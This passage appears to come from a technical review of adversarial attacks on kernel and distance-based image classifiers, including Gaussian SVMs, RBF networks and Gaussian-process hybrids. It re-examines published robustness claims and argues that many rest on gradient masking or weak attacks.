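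The attacker did not need to see the detector's parameters. Biggio and his co-authors trained substitute detectors on only 100 files labelled by the real one, and attacks built on the substitutes worked nearly as well as attacks that used the real detector's parameters. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports the same result for kernel SVMs. According to *Wild Patterns*, the PDF researchers Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable, although they had earlier supposed that such detectors would be robust.

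### Shortening the length scale

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, varied the smoothness of the kernel systematically. They wrote the Gaussian kernel as exp(−γ‖x−z‖²), so a larger γ means a shorter length scale, σ = 1/√(2γ). They trained two-class SVMs on pairs of digits from MNIST and from USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, and on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. An attack succeeded if plain descent changed the label within 30 steps. These are the results for the MNIST digits 1 and 2:

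| γ | σ | Accuracy without attack | Attack success, 1 to 2 | Attack success, 2 to 1 | Share of 1s with a nearby 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% | 68.4% |
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 15.2% | 35.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.1% |

On the MNIST digit pairs, attack success fell steeply as γ increased, while accuracy hardly changed. Han and Rubinstein call this drop a phase transition. The drop was more gradual on Spambase, where attacks that disguised spam as ordinary email succeeded 41.8% of the time at γ = 0.2 and 13.3% at γ = 100. Every attack on the linear SVMs for the MNIST pairs succeeded.

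Some of the successes at small γ also needed large changes. When Han and Rubinstein limited the change to 39.2 in total and 0.3 per pixel, the success rate for turning a 3 into a 4 at γ = 0.01 fell from 100% to 34.5%. It was still 12.5% at γ = 0.125, so the kernel's smoothness made much less difference under this limit.

The last column of the table gives their predictor of vulnerability, which is the percentage of the attacked class's support vectors that lie within 2/√γ (about 2.8 length scales) of a support vector of the other class. When this percentage is low, the two classes are separated by a gap in which the kernel has decayed, and gradient descent can get trapped there. The predictor can be computed without running an attack. It follows the success rate closely for 1s attacked towards 2, but it can be far off in other cases. For USPS 1s attacked towards 0 at γ = 0.06, it was 98.3%,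 although only 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. For MNIST 5s attacked towards 7 at γ = 0.1, it was 0.2%, but 41.8% succeeded.

Han and Rubinstein attribute the failures partly to vanishing gradients. But they scaled each step so that the most affected pixel moved by at least five grey levels, no matter how small the gradient was. A small gradient could not have stopped the attack unless it rounded to exactly zero, so the main problem was probably the gradient's direction.

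Suppose that an input's nearest training image from its own class is at distance 6, the nearest from the other class is at distance 9, and both have the same weight. At γ = 0.01, the push away from the input's own class is about as strong as the pull towards the other class. At γ = 0.5, the push is about four billion times stronger than the pull, so the attack moves the input away from its own class almost regardless of where the other class lies.

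### Attacking the ratio of two scores

For classifiers with more than two classes, Han and Rubinstein proposed a different attack. It takes the highest-scoring class i and the runner-up j, and lowers the ratio fᵢ/fⱼ instead of lowering fᵢ alone. The gradient of the ratio is

∇(fᵢ/fⱼ) = (fᵢ/fⱼ) · (∇fᵢ/fᵢ − ∇fⱼ/fⱼ).

The division cancels the exponential factor that shrinks a Gaussian kernel's gradient, as does the logarithmic remedy for underflow, log P − log N. If the constants are zero and a single training image dominates each score, a for class i and b for class j, the second bracket equals (a − b)/σ². A step against the gradient then moves the input in the direction from a to b, whatever the length scale.

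Han and Rubinstein point out that lowering the difference fᵢ − fⱼ would not work as well, because both scores and their difference can shrink without fⱼ ever exceeding fᵢ. The same concern applies to standard attacks on the softmax loss, because that loss depends on the scores only through their differences.

Han and Rubinstein tested the ratio attack on ten-class MNIST SVMs with γ = 0.5. Plain descent had succeeded on about 24% of the test images. The ratio attack succeeded on all of them, and did so for values of γ between 0.01 and 10. At γ = 0.5 the average total change was about 17.8, or roughly six grey levels per pixel. Linear SVMs under the same attack needed slightly more, about 20. The short length scale had therefore sent plain descent in the wrong direction, but adversarial examples were still within reach. They don't give the size of the changes at other values of γ, so the boundary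 may still have moved somewhat nearer or further away as γ changed.

Their transfer experiments support this reading, because a black-box attack beat a white-box one, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. They trained five Gaussian SVMs with γ = 0.5 on separate sets of 10,000 digits and used the ratio attack on one SVM to make adversarial examples for another. The second SVM misclassified between 65% and 72% of these. Plain descent with full access to two of the same SVMs had succeeded only 24% of the time.

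The ratio attack has a weakness when the runner-up's score fⱼ is negative, because it can then lower the ratio by raising fᵢ, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Han and Rubinstein found that fⱼ was always negative on USPS, where the attack succeeded on 71.2% of the digits, compared with 38.2% for plain descent. They suggested that a wide gap between the classes had made the model more robust, but the failures on the remaining 28.8% may instead reflect a badly chosen objective.

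Something similar happened in attacks meant to turn other MNIST digits into a 0, whose score was always negative. Few direct attacks succeeded, but turning the digit into a 6 first and then into a 0 doubled the success rate, so some of the failed attacks had missed adversarial examples that existed.

The ratio attack does not work on two-class SVMs, because one score is the negative of the other, so their ratio never changes. Han and Rubinstein therefore never retested the steep drops in the table with a stronger attack. The natural check would be an attack on log P − log N, which would apply to two classes. They also caution that they are not suggesting a larger γ makes a classifier robust. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as finding that reduced smoothness substantially increases robustness, and do not mention the ratio attack.

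In the MIT master's thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) found kernel classifiers and neural networks "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and his co-authors describe the thesis as a study of linear and Gaussian SVMs, and report that Gaussian SVMs are robust when properly tuned. Both findings could hold for different length scales and perturbation budgets, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. Wang also found theoretical evidence that ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned. If so, tuning an SVM for accuracy alone may not make it robust.

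### Regularisation as robustness

A theoretical result from before these attacks seems to promise more. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that an SVM's penalty on large weights is equivalent to protection against a certain kind of disturbance. For a linear SVM whose training examples no flat boundary can separate, these two problems have the same solution:

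- minimise the largest value that Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) can take when an adversary chooses the shifts δᵢ, subject to Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c;
- minimise c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

Shifting an example by δᵢ raises its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖·‖δᵢ‖, so a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖. The adversary can always reach this maximum by using the whole budget to shift one misclassified example, because the loss there rises in proportion to the shift. Such an example exists because the data are inseparable.

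The adversary in this theorem is weaker than the one in an adversarial attack. It has a single budget c for the entire training set, whereas an attacker can change every test image by ε. Giving each of 10,000 training images its own budget of ε would allow a total disturbance of 10,000ε, and protecting against that through the penalty would require a correspondingly large c. The theorem also concerns the loss on the training set, and the worst-case loss that the SVM minimises can still be high.

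For kernel SVMs, the disturbance is applied in feature space. A kernel K corresponds to a map Φ from inputs to this space, which usually has infinite dimension, and K(x, z) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(z). The kernel fixes these features, whereas a neural network learns its features. Xu and colleagues prove the same equivalence for shifts of Φ(xᵢ), again requiring inseparable data. A Gaussian kernel always makes the training examples separable in feature space, so for this kernel the second expression is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

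A guarantee in feature space does carry over to pixels, but the exchange rate can be poor. For a Gaussian kernel, a pixel change δ moves the image's point in feature space by

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ = √(2 − 2·exp(−‖δ‖²/2σ²)).

The distance between two images in the kernel's feature space can never exceed √2, or about 1.41. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 8/255, an L2 change of 0.88, moves the image by 0.12 in feature space when σ is 7.1 but by 0.80 when σ is 1. Because of the √2 limit, no classifier can guarantee two images of different classes a feature-space radius of more than 0.71 each, which corresponds to an L2 pixel change of about 0.76σ. With σ = 1, a guarantee in feature space therefore cannot cover the change of 0.88 for both images.

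The classifier may still withstand that change. Most points in feature space do not correspond to any image, so an attacker may be unable to produce the worst shift there by altering pixels. A weak guarantee in feature space is therefore not enough to determine whether the classifier is robust.

Xu and his co-authors give the extreme example of a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any change to a training image, however small, moves its point in feature space by the maximum distance of 1.41. The SVM can fit its training data and keep its protection in feature space, but it gives the same label to every image it has not seen. Shortening the length scale, as Han and Rubinstein did, makes the Gaussian kernel more like this one.

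## Output layers that measure distance to class centres

A Gaussian SVM compares an input with hundreds or thousands of stored examples. A neural network can do something similar with less computation by storing one point for each class, its centre, and scoring an input by its distance from each centre. An input far from every centre gets a low score for every class, so the network can assign low confidence to unfamiliar inputs.

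### Low confidence in a shallow network

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the simplest network of this kind on MNIST. It has no hidden layers and gives each digit the score

exp(−(x − μ)ᵀB(x − μ)),

where μ is the digit's centre and the matrix B determines how quickly the score fades in each direction. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25, this radial basis function (RBF) network misclassified 55.4% of the digits, compared with 99.9% for the one-layer softmax classifier. Its average confidence in its wrong labels was only 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier. On clean test digits its average confidence was 60.6%.

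Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" because their confidence is low when they are wrong. This is an unusual use of "immune", since an attacker who only wants a wrong label still succeeds more than half the time. FGSM takes a single step, so a stronger attack could only do better. The paper doesn't give the network's clean error rate, so some of the 55.4% may be digits that it got wrong without any attack.

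A ten-class softmax could not give a top confidence of 1.2%, because its highest probability is always at least 10%. The RBF scores are ten separate numbers that don't have to add up to one. If the wrong digit scored 0.012, the right one 0.004 and the others zero, dividing each score by the total would give 75% confidence in the wrong digit. The low confidence depends on keeping information about absolute distance, which normalisation removes.

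The RBF network's mistakes also resembled those of more linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues tested both shallow classifiers on adversarial examples made for a deeper network. When the RBF network and the deeper network were both wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 54.3% of the time, far above the 11% expected from random guessing among nine labels. The softmax classifier matched the deeper network 84.6% of the time.

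The RBF network did much better than the softmax classifier on inputs that resemble no digit. Given 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, it never assigned any digit a probability above 0.5, while the softmax classifier did so for 59.8% of them. This result may not carry over to adversarial examples, because the noise images are far from every centre and an adversarial example starts from a real digit.

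RBF units also generalise poorly, because each responds only near one point. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but every model whose responses were local enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

### Rejecting inputs far from every centre

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, attributed the training difficulty to vanishing gradients and proposed a loss that avoids them. Their network first computes features f(x) with convolutional layers, then measures a distance for each class k:

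dₖ(x) = ‖Aₖᵀf(x) + bₖ‖ₚᵖ.

The network predicts the class with the smallest distance. If p = 2 and Aₖ is the identity matrix, dₖ is the squared Euclidean distance from the centre −bₖ. With a narrower Aₖ, dₖ measures distance along only a few directions. The attacked network had ten features, two directions per class and p = 1, so its dₖ was a sum of absolute differences.

A score of the form exp(−d) is hard to train because it is flat far from the centre. At d = 50 its slope is about 2×10⁻²², too small to pull an example in. Habib Zadeh and colleagues therefore apply the loss to the distances themselves:

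J = Σ [d_y(x) + Σⱼ≠ᵧ max(0, λ − dⱼ(x))].

The first term pulls each training example towards its class's centre, and its slope with respect to distance is 1 at every distance. The second term pushes the example away from any other centre closer than λ. The loss used in the 1998 digit recogniser LeNet-5 stops pulling once an example is well inside the margin and much closer to its own centre than to the others. The new loss keeps pulling, which makes the clusters tighter.

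Tight clusters make it possible to reject unfamiliar inputs. The network refuses to give a label if

minₖ dₖ(x) > T.

Without this rule, it classified 99.22% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.06% for the same convolutional network with a softmax layer. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then chose T so that the network accepted and correctly labelled either 98% or 95% of clean digits.

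The attacks targeted the first 100 test digits and aimed for each of the nine wrong labels in turn. They included FGSM, an iterative version of it, and L-BFGS, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Some networks were also trained on digits with added Gaussian noise.

| Network | Wrong labels reached by FGSM, out of 9 | Wrong labels reached by the iterative attack, out of 9 | Average pixel change (root mean square) under L-BFGS |
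|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.049 |
| Softmax, noise in training | 2.18 | 1.16 | 0.075 |
| Deep-RBF, 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.072 |
| Deep-RBF, 98%, noise in training | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.116 |
| Deep-RBF, 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.063 |
| Deep-RBF, 95%, noise in training | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.108 |

Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that deep-RBF networks are much more resistant than the softmax network, especially to FGSM and the iterative attack. The FGSM results fit this conclusion. But when neither network was trained with noise, the iterative attack produced almost four times as many wrong labels on the deep-RBF network with the 98% threshold as on the softmax network, using changes more than three times as large. Without a common perturbation budget, it is hard to say which network did better.

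The iterative attack also missed most of the adversarial examples that existed. Against the softmax network it reached about one wrong label in nine, while L-BFGS reached nearly all of them. The paper doesn't state the L-BFGS success rate, but it can be inferred from the transfer results. In one of them, 0.11% of the L-BFGS examples fooled another network, which is possible only if there were more than 800 examples, out of a maximum of 900. By the same reasoning, L-BFGS also reached nearly all the wrong labels against the deep-RBF network with the 98% threshold and no noise. Rejection therefore stopped very few of these attacks, but it raised the average L2 size of the changes they needed from 1.4 to about 2.0.

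Even that advantage is uncertain. Any adversarial example that passes the stricter 95% threshold also passes the 98% threshold, so tightening the threshold can't make the smallest successful change smaller. Yet the average change fell from 0.072 to 0.063 at the stricter threshold. Either L-BFGS missed smaller changes at the looser threshold, or the two averages cover different sets of attacks.

Under the weaker attacks, training with noise appeared to help only the deep-RBF network. Under L-BFGS, it increased the input change needed to fool the deep-RBF network by 61% and the softmax network by 53%, so most of its benefit had little to do with the output layer.

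Habib Zadeh and colleagues also cite the network's very low confidence in the adversarial examples that fooled it as a sign of robustness. In several tests, this confidence was more than 10¹⁰⁰ times lower than for clean digits. But the adversarial examples had already passed the rejection test. The ratios are so large because the confidence is roughly exp(−d) and the accepted distances run into the hundreds. Outputs this small round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which could also have hidden the gradient from the attacks. Habib Zadeh and colleagues don't say whether the attacks followed the gradient of these outputs or of the distances.

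Untargeted attacks, which only lowered the correct class's score, mostly ended in regions that the network rejects. The paper treats these as failed attacks, but they would be errors under robust accuracy because the network no longer labels a legible digit correctly. Rejection is useful if a person can check the refused inputs, but it also lets an attacker easily make a system refuse legitimate ones.

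### Distance units in every layer

de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced every unit of the network, not just the output layer. Each unit computes

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²),

or one minus this value. The numbers wᵢ form the unit's centre, and uᵢ determines how much input i matters. Only the largest scaled difference counts, so small changes to hundreds of pixels don't add up as they do in a linear unit. However many inputs there are, the unit's slope is at most 0.86 times its largest uᵢ.

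This limit grows quickly when units feed into one another. For a four-layer network, de Alfaro reports a bound of about 43.7 on the slope from pixels to outputs. With ε = 0.3, that would allow an output to change by 13, although all outputs lie between 0 and 1. He says such bounds do not accurately describe a network's resistance to attack, and relies on experiments instead.

Training the units with ordinary gradients gave about 86% accuracy on MNIST. The exponential is nearly flat away from its centre, and the maximum passes the gradient to only one input. De Alfaro therefore computed the outputs as before but replaced two derivatives during training. He replaced the derivative of exp(−z), which is −exp(−z), with −1/√(1+z). At z = 9, this increases its magnitude from 0.0001 to 0.32. For the maximum, he passed part of the gradient to inputs close to the largest one. Accuracy rose to about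 97%.

At ε = 0.3, the new network kept 94.9% accuracy under FGSM and 93.3% under both PGD and a ten-step version of FGSM. An ordinary ReLU network's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 2.0% under FGSM and to 0.06% under the ten-step version. But PGD, run for 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points, only reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to 67.4%, while random noise alone reduced it to 79.4%. Because PGD missed adversarial examples for about two-thirds of the images on this undefended network, its results can't establish that the new network is robust.

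de Alfaro had implemented PGD with an optimiser that follows the gradient itself, whereas the usual L∞ version follows its sign. He suggests that his version concentrates on the pixels with the largest gradients and so explores the budget less effectively. He also used it for adversarial training of the ReLU networks that he compared with his own. Those networks then did poorly against FGSM, although training on the worst changes within a budget should also protect against FGSM's changes within it. His finding that the new units outperform adversarial training therefore rests on a weak version of adversarial training.

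The value of the remaining attack, which takes ten steps, depends on which gradient it followed, and de Alfaro doesn't specify this. With the true gradient, each of the 512 first-layer units responds to only one pixel at a time, so at least 272 of the 784 pixels have a gradient of zero, and a sign-based step leaves them unchanged. De Alfaro himself says that the gradient near valid inputs probably gives only limited information about where the adversarial examples are.

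The attacks may instead have followed the substitute gradients, which his code returns by default when the software differentiates a unit. This would resemble Athalye et al.'s backward pass differentiable approximation and could be stronger than using the true gradient. But he chose the substitutes because they made training work. Each has the right sign, but a pixel's gradient sums contributions from many paths through the network, and errors in their sizes can reverse the sign of the total. A convincing test would run sign-based PGD with each gradient, as well as an attack that uses neither.

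### Readable gradients as evidence against masking

RBF units can also go in front of an ordinary network. In *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) describe RBF-CNN, which compares each 3 × 3 patch of an image with templates learned from clean images, 24 for MNIST and 232 for CIFAR-10. It rebuilds each patch as a weighted average of the templates, with more weight on closer matches, and passes the rebuilt image to a convolutional network. A small change to a patch should barely alter the weights, so the rebuilt image should stay nearly the same. At test time, RBF-CNN also adds random noise to the templates and averages ten predictions.

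Nandy and colleagues trained a basic version on clean images and an augmented version that also saw noisy images and perturbations from PGD. These are their accuracies, in per cent, at an L∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MNIST, basic | MNIST, augmented | CIFAR-10, basic | CIFAR-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| PGD, white-box | 78.3 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 60.0 |
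| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 83.1 | 91.1 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| Adaptive, white-box | 39.4 | 88.4 | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| PGD transferred from an undefended network | 39.6 | 90.5 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| SPSA, black-box | 61.4 | 92.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 |

The adaptive attack averages the loss over 50 random draws of the noise and leaves the noise out when it computes gradients. Nandy and colleagues also show pictures of the augmented version's loss gradients, in which the outlines of objects are visible, while an ordinary network's gradients look like noise. They argue that such readable gradients ensure that the RBF and reconstruction layers do not cause gradient masking.

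The table contradicts this for MNIST. PGD examples made for an undefended network lowered the basic version's accuracy to 39.6%, while PGD with full access to the system (white-box PGD) left it at 78.3%. SPSA also lowered accuracy more than white-box PGD did. Both results are standard warning signs of gradient masking. The gap is smaller for the augmented version, whose gradients are readable. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the transferred examples and 94.9% under white-box PGD.

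A distance-based classifier can have readable gradients that don't help an attacker. The gradient of a Gaussian similarity is proportional to x − xᵢ, the difference between the image and a stored example, so when displayed as a picture it looks like two superimposed digits, one of them negative. It looks the same at every length scale, even those at which the gradient underflows or leads the attack far from any stored example. A readable gradient is therefore related to the content of the image, but following it may not lead to another class.

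Nandy and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, and their main robust accuracies are those under the strongest attack in each case. But for the basic version on MNIST, the adaptive attack did no better than the transfer attack, which needs no knowledge of the defence. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not account for the noise. An attack that combined the Carlini–Wagner loss with averaging over the noise might have done better than either, but the paper doesn't include one.

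Much of the measured robustness came from the noise. Removing it lowered the augmented version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 46.2% to 20.9%. On MNIST, adding noise raised accuracy under the same attack from 77.7% to 91.1% but lowered accuracy on transferred PGD examples from 93.7% to 90.5%. The noise probably made white-box attacks harder to carry out rather than making the classifier itself more robust, because a more robust classifier should have done better on the transferred examples too.

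### Fixed centres and a direct attack on them

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a softmax layer can already be described in terms of distances. For features z and a class with weights Wᵢ and constant bᵢ, the logit is

Wᵢ·z + bᵢ = −‖z − Wᵢ/2‖² + ‖Wᵢ‖²/4 + bᵢ + ‖z‖².

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are a squared distance from the centre Wᵢ/2 and a constant for each class. Conversely, picking the nearest of several fixed centres divides the feature space with flat boundaries, as a linear layer does. Replacing linear scores with distances therefore changes the labels only if the distance measure differs between classes, or if training with distances produces different features.

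Pang and colleagues aimed for different features. The softmax loss depends only on differences between logits, and they argue that this encourages the features of training examples to spread out thinly. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is

½‖z − μ_y‖²,

where μ_y is the centre of the correct class. They place the centres as far apart as possible before training and never move them. Each class's features then gather around its centre, and they expected these dense clusters to provide enough nearby examples for robust learning. They reported a significant improvement in robustness "even under strong adaptive attacks".

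Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, disputed that the paper had analysed adaptive attacks. They re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including this one, and found a stronger attack against each. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had observed that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect.

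The standard attack on the centre-loss network treats the negative distances −‖z − μᵢ‖ as logits and maximises the softmax loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap this large, the probabilities round to 0 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the loss has no gradient to follow. SPSA on the same loss would not help, because the loss would be zero at both points it compares.

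On CIFAR-10 the network kept 24% accuracy under the standard attack. Tramèr and colleagues first divided the logits by a large constant, which had worked against defensive distillation, and accuracy fell to 18%. Dividing the logits doesn't change the predicted labels, so the original attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

They then dropped the softmax loss and attacked the distances. For each wrong class i, they searched within the budget for the image that minimises

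‖z − μᵢ‖².

An image counted as broken if the attack succeeded for any of the wrong classes. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.031. The network and the budget were unchanged, so at least 23 of the original 24 percentage points had come from the attack's weakness.

The new loss fixes the rounding problem because it contains no exponentials, and its gradient with respect to the features is largest when the target centre is far away. It also moves the features towards a single class centre. When the features lie near their own centre, the nine other centres are about equally far away, so the softmax loss with logits divided by a large constant moves the features towards all nine at once, and therefore towards the middle of the feature space. If every centre is at distance R from the middle, the features must travel R to reach it, but only about 0.75R to cross the boundary with one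 chosen class. This may explain why dividing the logits was not enough.

A related defence from 2019 gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones instead of a centre. Several networks each predict one digit of the codeword, and the system picks the class whose codeword best matches their outputs. Its paper reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. Tramèr and colleagues took the second figure as proof of masking and traced it to a numerically unstable chain of sigmoids and logarithms in the code. They reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 20% by attacking the scores before the sigmoids with a margin loss, and then to below 5% by targeting each wrong class in turn, from five random starting points per class.

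## A Gaussian process on top of a convolutional network

A network with one centre per class measures distance but has no separate measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian process provides one through its variance, and it can compare an input with many stored points per class. In 2017 Bradshaw and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with a Gaussian process and concluded that the resulting hybrids, GPDNNs, are "much more robust to adversarial examples" than ordinary networks. Their experiments support a weaker claim, because the strongest attack they used often failed for reasons that probably had little to do with robustness.

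### The hybrid and its training

The MNIST hybrid has two convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 1,024 units and one of 100. The 100 features feed a Gaussian process with ten latent functions, one for each digit. Its kernel is a Gaussian kernel plus a white-noise term, which adds the same variance at every input. The plain network used for comparison has the same convolutional layers but connects the 1,024 units directly to ten logits and a softmax.

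Bradshaw and colleagues summarised up to 55,000 training digits with 100 inducing points, about ten per class. These points lie in feature space, so they don't correspond to particular images. They trained the convolutional network and the Gaussian process together by maximising the variational lower bound on batches of 250 images. The gradient passes back through the Gaussian process's matrix computations, so the network learns features that suit the kernel.

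The hybrid misclassified 0.7% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 1.0% for the plain network and 0.4% for a deeper softmax network. Its advantage over the plain network was largest when both had little training data. On CIFAR-10, Bradshaw and colleagues could not train a 40-layer hybrid from scratch, so they trained the network with a softmax for at least 225 passes through the data before switching to the Gaussian process. For the attacks they used a shallower CIFAR-10 network that did not need this first stage. Its error rate was 22.5% as a hybrid and 23.1% with a softmax.

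### The robustmax

The Gaussian process produces ten uncertain scores, which the hybrid converts into probabilities using a rule called the robustmax. The rule depends only on which score is highest. If the scores were certain, the class with the highest score would get a probability of 1 − β and the other classes would share β equally. Bradshaw and colleagues usually set β to 0.001.

Because the scores are uncertain, the classifier averages over them. If Pₖ is the probability that latent function k is the highest, then for ten classes

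pₖ = (1 − β)Pₖ + (β/9)(1 − Pₖ).

The output still has a gradient even though choosing the highest score is an abrupt operation, because Pₖ changes smoothly with the latent means and variances. With β = 0.001, no class can get a probability above 99.9% or below about 0.011%. The log probability of the correct class therefore never falls below −9.1, even when the hybrid is confidently wrong, whereas a softmax has no such lower limit.

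### One gradient step

Bradshaw and colleagues first tested the hybrid with FGSM, and on MNIST its error rate rose much more slowly with ε than the plain network's. They had started from Goodfellow and his co-authors' remark that shallow RBF networks are immune to adversarial examples, and this result seemed to extend that remark to an accurate deep classifier.

Bradshaw and colleagues then tested the hybrid on the adversarial examples made for the plain network, and it made more errors on these than on the examples made for itself. FGSM was therefore more effective with the plain network's gradient than with the hybrid's own, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. They explain that the direct attack is weak because one step can move the features out of their own class's cluster without moving them closer to another class.

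The hybrid still did better than the plain network on the transferred examples, but this comparison favours the hybrid because the attacker had full access to the plain network and none to the hybrid. The deeper softmax network is a fairer comparison, since the attacker had no access to it either, and its error rate was about the same as the hybrid's. The MNIST transfer test therefore provides no evidence that adding a Gaussian process helps the network classify these examples correctly more than adding layers does.

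FGSM was more effective against the hybrid on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The hybrid's error rate again rose more slowly than the softmax network's, and learning β during training helped it further. But Bradshaw and colleagues tested steps as small as about one grey level out of 256 and described both models as "very fragile". They suggest that the features of photographs may not form clusters as distinct as those of digits, so a step away from one class is more likely to enter another. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between the two CIFAR-10 networks, so the warning sign seen on MNIST is absent, although a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

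### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The second attack was the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner. To supply the logits it needs, Bradshaw and colleagues took the robustmax probabilities and worked out what the differences between logits would have been if a softmax had produced them. For the correct class y and a wrong class j, this difference is

zᵧ − zⱼ = log pᵧ − log pⱼ.

They attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset:

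| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks on the softmax network | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attacks on the hybrid | 381 | 207 |
| Average extra L2 distance for the hybrid, where the attack succeeded | 0.529 (pixels from −1 to 1) | 0.071 (pixels from 0 to 1) |
| Hybrid's error rate on examples made for the softmax network | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Softmax network's error rate on examples made for the hybrid | 3.1% | 1.6% |

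The extra distance on MNIST is about 0.26 when pixels run from 0 to 1, a modest gain because the nearest digit with another label is typically almost 9 away. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.071 corresponds to changing about 109 pixels by one grey level in all three colours. For one photograph of an aeroplane, the attack needed a change of 0.19 to fool the softmax network and 0.32 to fool the hybrid. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common L∞ budget, gives an L2 change of 1.74, more than five times the 0.32 that fooled the hybrid.

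The low error rates in the last two rows are weak evidence that either network is robust. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its examples lie just past the decision boundary of the network it was run on. A second network with a slightly different boundary will usually classify them correctly. Bradshaw and colleagues mention that other researchers got better transfer by running the optimiser for longer and dropping the penalty on distance.

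### Why the attack failed so often

The attack's failures can't be evidence of robustness, although they are the most striking result in the table. The attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so an attacker could replace the image of a 3 with an image of a 7.

When the attack fails on an MNIST digit, the software returns an image of zeros, which is plain grey on a scale from −1 to 1 and lies about 25 away from the digit. The hybrid assigns this grey image some label, so the image is misclassified for every failed digit with a different true label. For those digits, a binary search between the grey image and the digit would have located a decision boundary to within 0.01 in about twelve queries. That boundary might be far from the digit, but the attack would have reported a distance instead of a failure.

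Bradshaw and colleagues warn that they used the attack's default settings and didn't tune it. They hoped that reconstructing the logits would make those settings suitable. However, the reconstructed gap has a ceiling that real logits don't have. With β = 0.001 it cannot exceed

log(0.999 / 0.000111) ≈ 9.1,

and close to this ceiling it is almost flat.

How flat it is depends on how far apart the latent functions are. Suppose that only two classes are in contention, and let

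d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(v₁ + v₂),

the difference between their latent means measured in standard deviations of that difference. The probability that the first is higher is Φ(d), and its slope is the normal density at d. For β = 0.001 the numbers are:

| d | Slope of the probability | Reconstructed gap | Slope of the gap | Slope of the gap if β were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
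| 4 | 0.0001 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 |
| 8 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.1 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.1 |

At six standard deviations the probability's slope is of order 10⁻⁹. Taking logarithms recovers some of the gradient, but not enough. The last column shows that this is due to β rather than the Gaussian process, since without β the gap would get steeper as the latent functions moved apart. β keeps the probability of the losing class from falling below 0.011%, so its logarithm flattens too.

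A small slope matters because the attack balances the squared distance against c times the gap. Suppose that moving the image by one unit changes d by one. At a distance of 1, the squared distance has a slope of 2. For c times the gap to have an equal and opposite slope, c must be about 2 when d is 4, about 37,000 when d is 6, and about 4 × 10¹⁰ when d is 8. An attack with default settings can easily run out of steps or stop increasing c before c is large enough.

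Bradshaw and colleagues don't report how far apart the latent functions were, so saturation is the likely explanation but not an established one. Their CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with it. The CIFAR-10 hybrid learned a β of about 0.04, which lowers the ceiling on the gap to about 5.4 and caps the log probability of the correct class at −0.04. The images they attacked averaged −0.05 before any change, so most of them probably started close to the ceiling. We can't tell from the average how many were at six standard deviations and how many at three, where the gap still has a useful slope.

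### Attacking the latent means

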